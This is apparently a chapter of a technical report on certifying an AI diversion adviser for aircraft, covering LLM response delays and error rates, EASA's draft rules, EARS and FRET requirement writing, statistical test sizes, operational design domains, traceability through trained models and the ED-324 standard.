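Time limits rule out some designs. GPT-5.6-sol took an average of 13.4 rounds of decisions per emergency, which at 2 seconds a round (an illustrative figure) is about 27 seconds. Chatbots make such delays less noticeable by showing words as the model produces them, but a crew could then read "Continue to Airport A" before "only if the brakes are working" appears. Software also can't check an unfinished sentence, so the adviser should show only complete replies. Speaking a 60-word answer at 150 words a minute adds another 24 seconds.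 If the aircraft's faults change while the model is producing a reply, the software should discard that reply.

### Can a general test supply the error rate?

A general test can measure how often a language model guesses when it does not know a fact. Suppose one model guesses on 60% of the questions it cannot answer correctly, and another on 5%. A difference that large could affect which model a developer chooses.

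A 60% guessing rate means that the model guesses on 60% of the questions it can't answer, so its error rate also depends on how many it can answer. If it can answer 900 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, it gives 60 wrong answers, or 6%. If it can answer only 500, it gives 300, or 30%. The error rate in the cockpit also depends on the manuals, the search software and the questions that crews ask. It could be lower than in a general test, because the adviser is given the right page, or higher, because a reply that leaves out one condition counts as an error even if every sentence in it is true. A developer has to measure it on the complete system, with the exact version of the model that will be used in flight.

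### What EASA has proposed

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters of EASA's Proposed Issue 03, reports that the draft explicitly covers large language models and would allow off-the-shelf models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. However, the draft rules in NPA 2025-07 leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

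The limits on criticality make sense because learning assurance depends on evidence about the training data, and a company that buys a commercial model usually can't get much of that evidence. The supplier may also update a model that runs on its own servers, which would invalidate the developer's tests, so an adviser would need a frozen copy of the model.

### Free conversation or approved text?

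The case for free conversation is strongest when several things go wrong together. Many checklists deal with one fault at a time, so a crew with a brake fault, a fuel leak and a closed destination has to combine several checklists. One A320 pilot who tried LeRAAT said other systems do not bring together where the aircraft is, where it can go and why. But unusual combinations are also the hardest cases to test in advance, and a crew dealing with one has little time to check the model's answer.

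The alternative is to let the model interpret the question and choose a passage, while conventional software displays the approved text. With 400 checklists (again illustrative), the model has 400 possible answers plus "NOT IN MANUALS". A developer could write 50 wordings of a question for each checklist and mark all 20,000 answers automatically. With free replies, an expert would have to judge many of them one by one. The model could still choose the wrong checklist, such as the left engine's instead of the right's. The page should therefore show the checklist's title and the fault it covers before the first step, so that the crew can compare them with the aircraft's own message. If two checklists conflict, the adviser should show both and point out the conflict without merging them.

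This restriction would make the diversion adviser only slightly less useful. It already compares airports using conventional calculations and a ranking model, and fixed sentences can report the result. The language model would mainly save the crew from searching through menus.

Free text is more clearly suited to use on the ground, where an airline could have a language model draft summaries that experts check before loading them onto the aircraft. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified.

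Whether to allow free conversation during the cruise is harder to decide. Crews have time then to read the source beside the answer, but they might come to depend on the feature and struggle without it in an emergency. A trial that gave the same crews both designs would help settle this. For now, approved text is the safer choice for anything a crew might act on in flight.

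## How can these behaviours be written as requirements that can be checked?

Suppose the adviser's specification contains the sentence "The system shall signal uncertainty appropriately." Nobody would object to it, but nobody could test it either. One programmer might add a percentage and another a coloured bar, and a tester would have no grounds for failing either of them. To repair the sentence, its author has to answer five questions. (All figures for the adviser in this section are illustrative.)

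| Question | The requirement after answering it |
|---|---|
| Which component? | The ranking page shall signal uncertainty appropriately. |
| Under what condition? | When the first two airports are close, the ranking page shall signal uncertainty appropriately. |
| What response? | When the first two airports are close, the ranking page shall show "CLOSE" beside both. |
| By when? | When the first two airports are close, the ranking page shall show "CLOSE" beside both within 1 second. |
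| Measured how? | When the scores of the first two airports differ by 16 points or less, the ranking page shall show "CLOSE" beside both within 1 second. |

The limit of 16 points follows from the earlier margin of 8 points either way, since the ranges of two scores overlap when the scores are no more than 16 apart. A tester can now enter pairs of scores 16 and 17 points apart and check that the label appears only for the 16-point gap. Validation is still needed to establish whether 16 is the right limit.

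### Sentence patterns

Engineers at Rolls-Royce developed a set of sentence patterns for requirements in 2009 while rewriting part of Europe's certification rules for aircraft engines. *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, by Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, describes five patterns, which put any preconditions first, then the trigger, the system and its response.

| Behaviour | Pattern | Diversion adviser |
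|---|---|---|
| Always active | The … shall … | The adviser shall show the age of every weather report. |
| Event-driven | When …, the … shall … | When a pilot asks for a ranking, the adviser shall show one, or the reason there is none, within 5 seconds. |
| State-driven | While …, the … shall … | While the adviser is recovering, it shall keep the new ranking hidden. |
| Unwanted | If …, then the … shall … | If fault messages stop for 10 seconds, then the adviser shall remove everything it has calculated. |
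| Optional feature | Where …, the … shall … | Where the aircraft has a voice interface, the adviser shall also accept typed questions. |

Unwanted behaviour has its own pattern because, in the experience of Mavin and colleagues, early requirements often leave it out and adding it later is expensive. The pattern uses the word "If", so a reviewer can search a specification for that word to see how many failures it covers.

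The rewritten engine rules were free of five of the eight problems the team looked for, which included ambiguity, omission and untestability. That result comes from one section of one regulation, rewritten at the company that devised the method. But according to BCS's *Authoring natural language requirements with EARS*, the method can be tried with little training and no special software, and its users include Bosch, Honeywell and Siemens.

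The adviser's rule about old weather can be written in EARS form as "If the weather report for any candidate airport is more than 70 minutes old, then the adviser shall remove the ranking and show the reason within 2 seconds." This does not specify whether the adviser must keep the ranking off the screen afterwards. A programmer could remove the ranking once, let it return at the next update, and claim to have complied.

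### From structured English to temporal logic

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) closes these gaps by translating restricted English into temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) describes the current grammar. A requirement has up to seven fields, in this order: scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory.

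The weather rule becomes:

```
whenever oldest_weather_age > 70 the adviser shall
within 2 seconds satisfy (!ranking_shown & reason_shown)
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule has no scope, so it applies all the time. FRET can't express "for any airport" directly, so other software must first find the age of the oldest report among the candidates. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) uses extra variables in a similar way for seven requirements of an inspection robot.

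Let p stand for "the oldest report is more than 70 minutes old" and q for "the ranking is hidden and the reason is on the screen". In standard notation, the rule is:

G (p → F[0,2] q)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,2] means "at some moment in the next 2 seconds". FRET lays out its formulas differently.

The word "whenever" matters. With "upon" in its place, the rule would apply only at the moment when the report becomes too old:

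G ((p ∧ ¬Y p) → F[0,2] q)

Y p means "p was true one step earlier", so the part in brackets is true only when p has just become true. A NASA tutorial on FRET gives requirement writers a choice between applying the rule every time the conditions hold and applying it only when they become true.

Even the "whenever" version has a loophole, because q has to be true only at some moment in each 2-second period. A ranking that flashed on and off every second would comply. A second requirement closes the loophole by keeping the ranking hidden while the report is still too old:

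G (Y (p ∧ q) → q)

| What the adviser does once the report is too old | "Upon" | "Whenever" | "Whenever" plus the second requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the ranking after 1 second for good | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Removes it after 3 seconds | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Removes it after 1 second, then restores it 10 seconds later | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Flashes it on and off every second | Pass | Pass | Fail |

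If a requirement leaves out the timing field, FRET assumes "eventually", so an adviser that removed the ranking after landing would comply.

### Two requirements that no adviser could meet

Suppose one stakeholder asks for a recommendation in every emergency, and another wants the adviser to withdraw its advice when the fuel data are invalid. Both requests sound sensible:

- G (emergency → recommendation)
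- G (fuel_invalid → ¬recommendation)

If fuel data fail during an emergency, the first formula requires a recommendation and the second forbids it. A simple consistency check could miss this conflict, because both formulas are true on any flight where the two events never coincide. FRET also offers a stricter check, realizability, which tests whether a system could meet every requirement for all possible inputs. The pair fails this check because the adviser cannot prevent an emergency and a fuel data failure from coinciding.

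The first requirement conflicts with every rule for withdrawing advice, including the weather rule, so changing its condition to "emergency and valid fuel data" would not be enough. It is safer to refer to the mode table and require a recommendation only while the adviser is in full-advice mode. A crew could then have an emergency and no recommendation, so a further requirement should specify what they get instead, such as the airport facts that are still valid and the message "NO RANKING. Fuel data invalid". The check can find the conflict, but people have to decide which requirement takes priority. Here the hazard assessment supports withdrawing the advice, because it generally ranked misleading advice as worse than none.

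Lockheed Martin's published set of ten flight-control problems contained the same kind of conflict. One requirement sent an autopilot from its transition state to standby when the pilot was in control. Another sent it from transition to normal operation when the system was supported and the sensor data were good. Both conditions could be true at once. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) added "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement, and the analysis software then proved that the autopilot model met the revised requirement.

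Realizability checks can also expose impossible deadlines. In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues wrote requirements for a NASA concept aircraft that cruises on its wings and lands using its rotors. They required it to switch to rotor-borne flight within 10 time steps, starting at 120 knots and losing at most 10 knots per step. FRET showed that this was impossible in 10 steps but possible in 11, because the aircraft needs 10 steps to slow to 20 knots and can change mode only at the next step. The adviser's 2-second limit would also be impossible to meet if its software checked the age of weather reports only every 5 seconds.

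The first draft of those requirements also didn't require the aircraft to stay in each mode until a condition for leaving it was met, so an aircraft could jump straight from wing-borne to rotor-borne flight without violating any requirement. The team added a "stay" requirement for each mode. The adviser's mode table needs "stay" requirements too, or a ranking could disappear for no reason without violating any requirement.

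### What else did FRET find in aerospace projects?

The ten Lockheed Martin problems came with computer models of the systems and 74 requirements in plain English. Mavridou and colleagues could express 69 of the requirements in FRET. Two of the others were so unclear that even the team's control engineer could not interpret them. The analysis software Kind 2 then tested 64 requirements against the models. It proved that the models met 23 and found counterexamples to another 23. It reached no answer on the remaining 18 within the two-hour limit.

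A counterexample shows that a model violates a requirement, but not which of the two is wrong. Under one requirement, if an aircraft was banked more than 30 degrees when the pilot switched on a mode that holds the bank angle, the autopilot had to hold 30 degrees in the same direction. In the counterexample, the aircraft was banked 90 degrees to one side, but the autopilot's target was zero, which had been the aircraft's bank angle one step earlier. The team rewrote the requirement to match the model's behaviour, and the software proved the new version, but they still believed that the model was at fault. A developer should therefore record why a requirement changed, because proving the changed requirement does not show whether the original behaviour was right.

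One of the ten problems was a small neural network with two inputs and two hidden layers. Kind 2 neither proved nor disproved any of the network's four requirements. Analysis software may have improved in the six years since, but a developer should not count on proving what a trained model will do in every case.

Much of the benefit of FRET seems to come before any analysis. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes work with an aerospace company on an aircraft engine controller that had 14 requirements in plain English. Several of them contained the phrase "under sensor faults". Its first version in FRET was a single true-or-false variable, which made it obvious that nobody had defined a sensor fault. It turned out to mean a reading that was missing or too far from its normal value. All 14 requirements also lacked details of when the response should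 end. After ten months of monthly meetings, the set had grown to 42 definitions, including the 14 parent requirements, and these were more precise than the originals. The company's engineers said that FRET was useful because it made them think about what the English sentences meant.

*Plenty to FRET About* (2026), on robots that help people get dressed, describes a later version of FRET that can also simulate requirements, check whether a system can meet them and export them to other analysis tools. It can group detailed requirements under a general one, but only to organise them, so meeting all the detailed requirements doesn't prove that the system meets the general one.

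### Requirements that hold only statistically

A single flashing ranking shows that the adviser breaks the weather rule. The trained model's developers expect some errors, so one bad ranking doesn't show that the model breaks a requirement. A requirement on the model therefore needs a limit on errors, a confidence level and a population, meaning the set of cases the limit applies to.

For example: "On diversions inside the ODD, the model shall rank first an airport that experts would reject in at most 1% of cases, shown with 95% confidence." Suppose the model makes no errors in n independent test cases. The developer can claim the limit p with confidence C if:

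(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

With p = 0.01 and C = 0.95, n has to be at least 299. A model with a 1% error rate would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. The next table applies the same confidence level to four requirements.

| Quantity | Limit | Population | A test result that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Experts reject at most 1% of first-placed airports | Diversions inside the ODD, in the proportions the airline expects | 299 cases with no error, or 473 with one |
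| Missed detections | The monitors miss at most 10% of wrong rankings | Wrong rankings from this version of the model | 29 wrong rankings with none missed, or 46 with one missed |
| False alarms | The monitors reject at most 1% of correct rankings | Correct rankings from the same diversions | 299 rankings with no false alarm, or 473 with one |
| Calibration error | Stated confidence is within 5 percentage points of the observed rate | Rankings in one confidence band, such as those near 90% | About 385 cases, with a measured gap of 2 points or less |

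The limit on missed detections may be the hardest to test. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the developer needs about 2,900 diversions to collect 29 wrong rankings. Corrupting the inputs would produce errors faster, but it would change the population being tested, and a monitor that catches artificial errors may miss natural ones.

A system that only just meets its limit will usually fail the test. Monitors with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would produce no false alarms in 299 correct rankings only 22% of the time. The developer needs either a much better system or a larger sample. This method is impractical for very low limits, since a limit of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 cases without an error.

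The cases also have to be independent. If one storm closes an airport and 40 flights divert, the model may get all 40 right or wrong for the same reason, so they provide much less evidence than 40 unrelated diversions. Mountain airports, where the model is wrong more often, need their own limit and sample.

FRET's newest field can express part of such a requirement:

```
whenever ranking_wrong the monitor shall with probability >= 0.9
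within 2 seconds satisfy ranking_flagged
```

Mavridou and colleagues' grammar puts the probability after "shall", where it covers only the response. They also considered putting it at the start of the sentence, where it would cover the whole rule. Suppose 1% of rankings are wrong and the monitor never flags anything. The rule "if a ranking is wrong, the monitor flags it" is still true of the 99% of rankings that are correct, so with the probability at the start, the monitor would easily meet a 90% requirement.

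FRET translates these sentences into formulas in probabilistic temporal logic, which other software can check against a mathematical model of the system. For a trained model, the probabilities have to come from tests, so the developer must also state a confidence level and a population alongside the formula, which has no field for either.

### Defining the operating conditions

"Inside the ODD" means nothing until somebody has defined the ODD. The ODD applies only to the trained model, while the operational domain (OD) covers the conditions in which crews may use the whole adviser. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a way to get from one to the other:

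1. Describe the users, their tasks and some typical scenarios, including ones outside the system's limits.
2. List the OD in a table, with fixed surroundings, weather and communications, and moving things such as aircraft. Mark each condition as included or excluded.
3. Divide the system into functions and identify those that a trained model performs.
4. Select the conditions that matter to that model, and convert them into the quantities it receives.
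5. Add the expected distribution of each quantity and its source, such as a sensor.

One example is a collision-avoidance adviser that uses neural networks. Its OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The network that advises on climbs and descents needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its ODD covers differences of up to 10,000 feet in either direction. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so the difference can change by at most 10,000 feet in the 60 seconds the network covers.

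The diversion adviser needs similar conversions:

| OD, for the whole adviser | ODD, for the ranking model |
|---|---|
| Any position on the airline's routes | Flight time to each airport, 5 to 180 minutes |
| Any runway in the navigation database | Runway left over after landing, 0 to 2,500 metres |
| Any fuel load the aircraft can carry | Fuel left after landing, 1 to 12 tonnes |
| Any fault the aircraft reports | 25 single faults and 40 listed pairs |

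A flight with an unlisted pair of faults is inside the OD but outside the ODD. On such a flight, the adviser should still show airport facts, but no ranking.

Werner and colleagues list 16 attributes in the operational design domain (ODD) of the network that advises on turns, while an earlier project listed six for a similar system. The earlier list didn't specify the type of aircraft, so helicopters could have entered the training data. The new ODD is more detailed but still unrealistic in setting the pilot's reaction time at zero, which follows earlier research and, taken literally, excludes every human pilot. Its distribution column is blank except for constants, because the developer has yet to collect the data that the distributions depend on.

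The paper acknowledges that a table of separate ranges can't express conditions that depend on each other. Suppose the model's performance is known for crosswinds up to 30 knots on dry runways but only up to 15 knots on wet ones. The table would list "0 to 30 knots" and "dry or wet", which wrongly includes 30 knots on a wet runway. The developer can add a formula, G (wet → crosswind ≤ 15), and have the input monitor check it.

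### Deriving the conditions from data

Experts may not know how dozens of conditions interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recorded operations instead. Each recorded case gives a new case a closeness score between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. The method combines the scores:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

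If a new diversion scores 0.6 against one recorded diversion, 0.5 against another and zero against the rest, its combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A new case is inside the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold with conformal prediction, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of future cases of the same kind. If the developer also has examples that must stay outside the ODD, the method narrows the influence of nearby recorded cases until those examples score below a set limit.

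The team tested the method on collision-avoidance data for which they already knew the correct ODD, allowing 10% wrongful exclusions. Over 99% of the test cases that the method accepted were inside the ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the valid cases for vertical advice and 46% for horizontal advice. It excluded more than 10% because the allowance applies to cases like the recorded ones, and many of the test cases came from parts of the valid range that the recordings didn't cover.

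Such a boundary would make the adviser cautious about unfamiliar situations and could leave many crews without a ranking. It could also be too permissive, because the method measures how common a situation is, not how safe it is. If crews had often landed with too little fuel, the ODD would include those landings. Christensen and colleagues present the method as a supplement to expert judgement, and Werner and colleagues find it unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD defined from data. A sensible use is to compare the ODD defined from data with the experts' table. Recorded diversions outside the table may reveal a missing condition, while parts of the table with no recorded diversions show where the developer needs more data.

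### How can anyone know that the list is complete?

Software can check some kinds of completeness, such as whether the mode table specifies a response to every combination of the listed conditions. The missing "stay" requirements show that this check is worth doing, although software can't find a condition that nobody listed.

Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, a set of requirements is complete when every later item traces to a requirement and evidence shows that every requirement is met. The system that recommended Hanover could have passed that test, because if no requirement mentioned other diverting traffic, no link would be missing.

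An ODD is complete when it omits no condition relevant to safety. Werner and colleagues recommend review by independent experts, a comparison with industry standards, and a search of datasets that the developer did not use to write the list of conditions. They also treat leaving a condition out as an assumption that it doesn't affect the system, which the developer must justify. For the adviser, the team could write down "other diverting traffic does not affect the choice of airport" and ask pilots whether they agree; the pilots who avoided Hanover would have rejected it.

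A developer can also estimate how complete the list of conditions is. Suppose experts review 1,000 past diversions and note every condition that affected the choice of airport. If 12 of those conditions appear in only one diversion each, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, suggests that roughly 12 in 1,000 future diversions will involve a condition not yet on the list. If only two such conditions remain after another 1,000 reviews, the list is probably close to complete for the airline's current routes. The estimate depends on the experts recognising the relevant conditions, and the developer would have to redo it if the airline opened routes to a new region.

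## How can a requirement be traced through a trained model?

A clear requirement is only useful to a regulator if the developer can show that the finished adviser meets it. For ordinary airborne software, developers do this through traceability: recorded links from each hazard to requirements, code, tests and results, and back again. These links break at a trained model, and learning assurance has to fill the gap. (All figures for the adviser in this section are illustrative.)

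### The conventional chain

Developers must connect what their software does to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one, as Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. Under DO-178C, the chain for the adviser's runway check could look like this:

| Link | Runway check |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The adviser shall not list as usable a runway shorter than the required landing distance. |
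| High-level software requirement | The runway check shall mark a runway unusable if it is shorter than the landing distance for the reported faults. |
| Low-level software requirement | If `runway_m` is less than `required_m`, set `usable` to false. |
| Source code | `if (runway_m < required_m) usable = false;` |
| Tests | Runways of 2,299, 2,300 and 2,301 metres, with 2,300 required |
| Results | Unusable, usable, usable |

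Reviewers follow the links from requirements to code to find missing functions, and from code back to requirements to find functions that nobody requested.

Developers write the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If no test ran a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. At level C, the tests must run every statement. Level B adds both outcomes of every decision, and level A adds proof that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome.

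### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the ranking model is a small neural network that takes five figures about an airport, passes them through two layers of 32 nodes and produces a score. Training sets the network's 1,281 internal numbers, called parameters. One requirement might be that extra fuel at landing never lowers an airport's score. Whether the model meets this requirement depends on the combined effect of all 1,281 parameters, and no single one implements it.

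The code that runs the network is easy to trace, because it only multiplies and adds in the order the design specifies. But the same code would run a network filled with random numbers, so a complete trace through the code provides no evidence that the ranking is good.

Structural coverage has the same weakness. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100% coverage.

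### What learning assurance puts in its place

In Issue 02, EASA draws the learning assurance process as a W. The first half runs from requirements down to training and back up to verification of the trained model. The second half runs down to implementation and back up to verification on the aircraft's computer.

| Stage | What the developer does | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements (DA-02 to DA-05) | Defines the model's requirements, its ODD and the quality of data it needs | Links from the ODD to the OD; rules for the data's accuracy, origin, labels and independence |
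| Data collection and checking (DM-01 to DM-07) | Collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides them into training, validation and test sets | A repeatable record of every operation since the original source; checks for gaps, errors and bias |
| Training (LM-01 to LM-07) | Chooses a type of model, trains it and compares versions on the validation set | The model's design, settings and training curves; predicted limits on its error in service |
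| Model verification (LM-08 to LM-16) | Runs the model on the test set and on noisy, extreme and out-of-domain inputs | Error rates, stability and robustness results; a final description of the model |
| Implementation (IMP-01 to IMP-05) | Converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer | A list of conversions and their effects; ordinary software and hardware records |
| Verification on the target computer (IMP-06 to IMP-12) | Repeats the tests there, with realistic connections to other systems | Differences from the trained model, with explanations; a test result for each requirement |

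Some of this evidence is hard to produce. EASA suggests checking for gaps in the data by dividing each input's range into intervals and counting the cases in each combination. With ten inputs and four intervals each, there are about a million combinations, so 20,000 diversions would leave at least 98% of them empty. LM-16 is more manageable because the developer only needs to cover all pairs of ODD parameters, which comes to 720 combinations here. However, a data set that covers every pair may still contain no diversion with a brake fault, a wet runway and a tailwind together.

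Some requirements arise only during this work and don't trace to any higher-level requirement. EASA calls these derived requirements and wants the developer to send them all to the safety assessment. For example, EASA mentions filling in a missing value with the average as a data-cleaning step. If the flight software did the same, it could replace a missing crosswind with an average of 8 knots, and the adviser would rank the airport on a wind that nobody had measured. A safety analyst would recognise this as a source of misleading advice, even if a programmer saw it as routine tidying.

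LM-04 requires a limit on the generalisation gap between development and service. One formula in EASA's guidance is:

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training cases, d measures the complexity of the type of model, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With 20,000 diversions, a complexity of 1,000 and a 5% chance, the limit is 43 percentage points, which is useless. Reducing it to the 0.4 points assumed in the earlier safety assessment would take about 900 million diversions. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and points to limits calculated from a large separate test set. The sample sizes in the previous section came from this kind of calculation. In practice, much of the trace therefore depends on the quality of the test set.

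Moving the model to the aircraft's computer can also change its outputs. Suppose rounding makes the gap between two airports' scores 16.1 points on the training computer but 15.9 on the aircraft's. The "CLOSE" label, which applies to gaps of 16 points or less, would then appear only on the aircraft. The developer therefore decides in advance how much the two versions' outputs may differ, then compares them. Conversions that could affect the model's behaviour, such as removing nodes or storing parameters less precisely, belong in the training stage, so that model verification covers them.

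### ED-324/ARP6983

EASA's objectives set out what a developer should show, and the industry standard is meant to provide an agreed process for showing it. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is the seventh draft. It covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control equipment, but only for models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. A developer can't use it if the safety assessment puts the model above level C. The first issue also leaves out cybersecurity and human factors, so it would not address pilots who follow a bad recommendation to Hanover.

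The standard's basic unit is the machine-learning constituent, made up of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. For the adviser, this would include the code that turns weather reports into model inputs. Including that code is sensible because a unit-conversion error there would spoil the output of even a perfect model. A constituent can contain several separate pieces of software and hardware, or it can be part of a single piece that also contains ordinary code.

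The process starts after conventional system development has set the constituent's requirements. The developer then defines its architecture, manages the data, designs and trains the model, and verifies the results. After that, DO-178C applies to the software and DO-254 to the hardware, both unchanged. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers have to check the whole system or software to confirm that the implemented model still matches the trained one, because they can't confirm this by checking individual software or hardware items.

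The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and it equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. By this account, a "correct" model can give wrong answers if they are rare enough, whereas a wrong answer from the runway check would be a defect that the developer has to fix or justify.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. An older EUROCAE page gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments, the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists ED-324 as a draft. The page lists the supporting information and worked examples for June 2027. A developer starting work in December 2026 can use the draft as a guide but can't cite it as an accepted way to comply. EASA and the FAA would still have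 to recognise it after publication.

### Where US and European engineers agree

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. In a 2025 comparison, they found that EASA and the FAA agree on much of the technical problem. Both want to start with frozen models in less critical functions. The joint committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

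EASA is writing general guidance before it approves the first applications, while the FAA is settling individual projects through "issue papers" and plans broader standards later. EASA's main concern about ED-324 is that it will come too late to support the agency's AI rules. The FAA thinks ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence of six properties: the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data.

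This difference matters most when one sort of evidence is strong and the other is weak. A developer could have perfect training records for a model that is wrong too often, or good test results on cases whose origin nobody can establish. Neither should be enough for approval. But EASA also requires test results on the finished model, and the FAA's list includes the data, so one trace could probably serve both agencies.

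The closest precedent for the diversion adviser is a Collins function that recommends cruising levels to pilots. Collins replaced a slow algorithm with a compact neural network and chose a function at level D so that Collins and the FAA could concentrate on the new evidence. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how the network could comply.

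A diversion adviser would be harder to approve. Collins already had an algorithm that could presumably supply a reference answer for any test case, but no such algorithm exists for choosing the best diversion airport, so experts have to label each case. Cofer works for Collins, so the paper is not an independent assessment of the project.

### One trace from end to end

The runway check has a conventional trace. Ranking the airports that pass it depends on the trained model, so this is the more difficult example:

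| Item | Content | Type of link to earlier items |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The adviser puts first a usable airport that experts would reject, and no monitor flags it (major) | Starting point |
| Safety requirement | This shall happen in at most 1 in 1,000 diversions | Judgement, agreed with the regulator |
| Model requirement | The model shall make this error in at most 1% of all diversions and 5% of those involving mountain airports | Logical: 1% × 10% = 0.1% (with the monitor requirement) |
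| Monitor requirement | The monitors shall miss at most 10% of these errors | Logical, from the same sum |
| Data requirement | 3,000 independent test diversions, including 150 with mountain airports, labelled by captains who have not seen the model's answers | Statistical: the sample has to represent future diversions |
| Test | Run model 1.3 and its monitors on all 3,000 cases on the aircraft's computer | Logical: it measures the quantities that the requirements limit |
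| Result | 18 errors, all flagged, of which 11 involved mountain airports | Statistical: it supports a claim only at a stated confidence |

The results support only some of the requirements. The model made no unflagged errors in 3,000 cases, which is just enough to show with 95% confidence that it meets the safety requirement. Its overall error rate was 0.6%, with an upper limit of about 0.9% at the same confidence, so it also meets the overall error requirement. But it was wrong in 7.3% of the mountain cases, which exceeds the 5% limit. The monitors caught all 18 errors, but that is too few to show that they would miss at most 10%, and the result is consistent with a miss rate of up to 15%.

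The safety requirement therefore has enough evidence even though one of the requirements below it doesn't. This is possible because the test measured the combined result directly. If the developer had shown the model and monitor requirements separately, each with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both were true would be only 90%. Adding logical links doesn't reduce confidence in this way. Testing the top requirement directly is therefore worthwhile wherever the data allow it.

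### What retraining reopens

The developer now adds 400 mountain diversions to the training data and retrains the model to produce version 1.4. Retraining can change all 1,281 parameters, so new errors might appear at coastal airports unrelated to the added data. The developer therefore can't carry over any of model 1.3's test results. By contrast, if an engineer changes one line of the fuel program, the trace shows which requirements and tests the change could affect.

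The old test set is also compromised, because the developer used its results to decide what data to add. EASA warns that this kind of iteration may require a new independent test set. At one diversion per 10,000 flight hours, an airline that flies a million hours a year would need 30 years to collect another 3,000 cases. A developer who expects to retrain should therefore set aside several unused test sets at the start, probably by combining data from many airlines and adding simulated cases.

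Retraining can change a requirement. The 16-point limit for the "CLOSE" label is twice the earlier model's margin of 8 points. If the new model's margin is 7 points, the limit should be 14, and the developer has to change the requirement and its tests. The developer also has to recalibrate the other monitors, because the new model may make different errors.

The hazard, the safety requirement and the calculation that divides the requirement between the model and the monitors can stay the same, as can the whole trace for the runway check. The developer needs version control for the data sets and data-processing tools, as well as for the code, to know which evidence belongs to which model. EASA requires this version control under CM-01.

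### Is a black box acceptable?

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-related uses in aviation if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. The association accepts that AI can support analysis, but wants AI on board aircraft to meet the same standards as any other system.

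How much this rules out depends on what "understand or track" means. Engineers can track how a frozen network reached a score by recording every input and calculation, but they may still not understand why that combination of 1,281 numbers favours Airport B. Researchers have found readable patterns inside a runway-detection model, as described earlier, but seeing which patterns are active doesn't prove that the model meets a requirement for every input.

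The objection is strongest when a readable alternative works nearly as well. For the diversion adviser, that could be a weighted scoring formula like the one in the tablet assistant, or a set of learned if-then rules. A developer should compare one of these with the network before asking a regulator to accept the network. If the network chooses only slightly better airports, the loss of traceability is probably not worth it.

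The main counterargument is that a conventionally verified monitor can make an opaque model acceptable. Regulators don't accept this automatically, so the developer has to show in the safety assessment that the monitor prevents the dangerous outcome. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither agency reduces the assurance required of a model just because it is part of a larger system, and the Collins network received no such reduction.

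One way to test whether a hazard's trace needs to pass through the model is to imagine replacing the model with a random number generator. The conventional runway check would still remove every runway that was too short, so that hazard doesn't depend on the model and its trace doesn't need to include it. As in the hazard assessment, engineers must instead show that the check and its data are correct, which is an advantage because they can trace both by established methods.

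The random generator would also put the usable airports in a random order, and no simple rule could reliably detect this. If engineers could write a complete rule for the best order, they could use it in place of the model. The monitors for ranking errors detect only signs of trouble, so the developer has to measure how many of this model's errors they miss. The developer therefore still has to show that the model itself ranks airports well, with the monitors as additional support.

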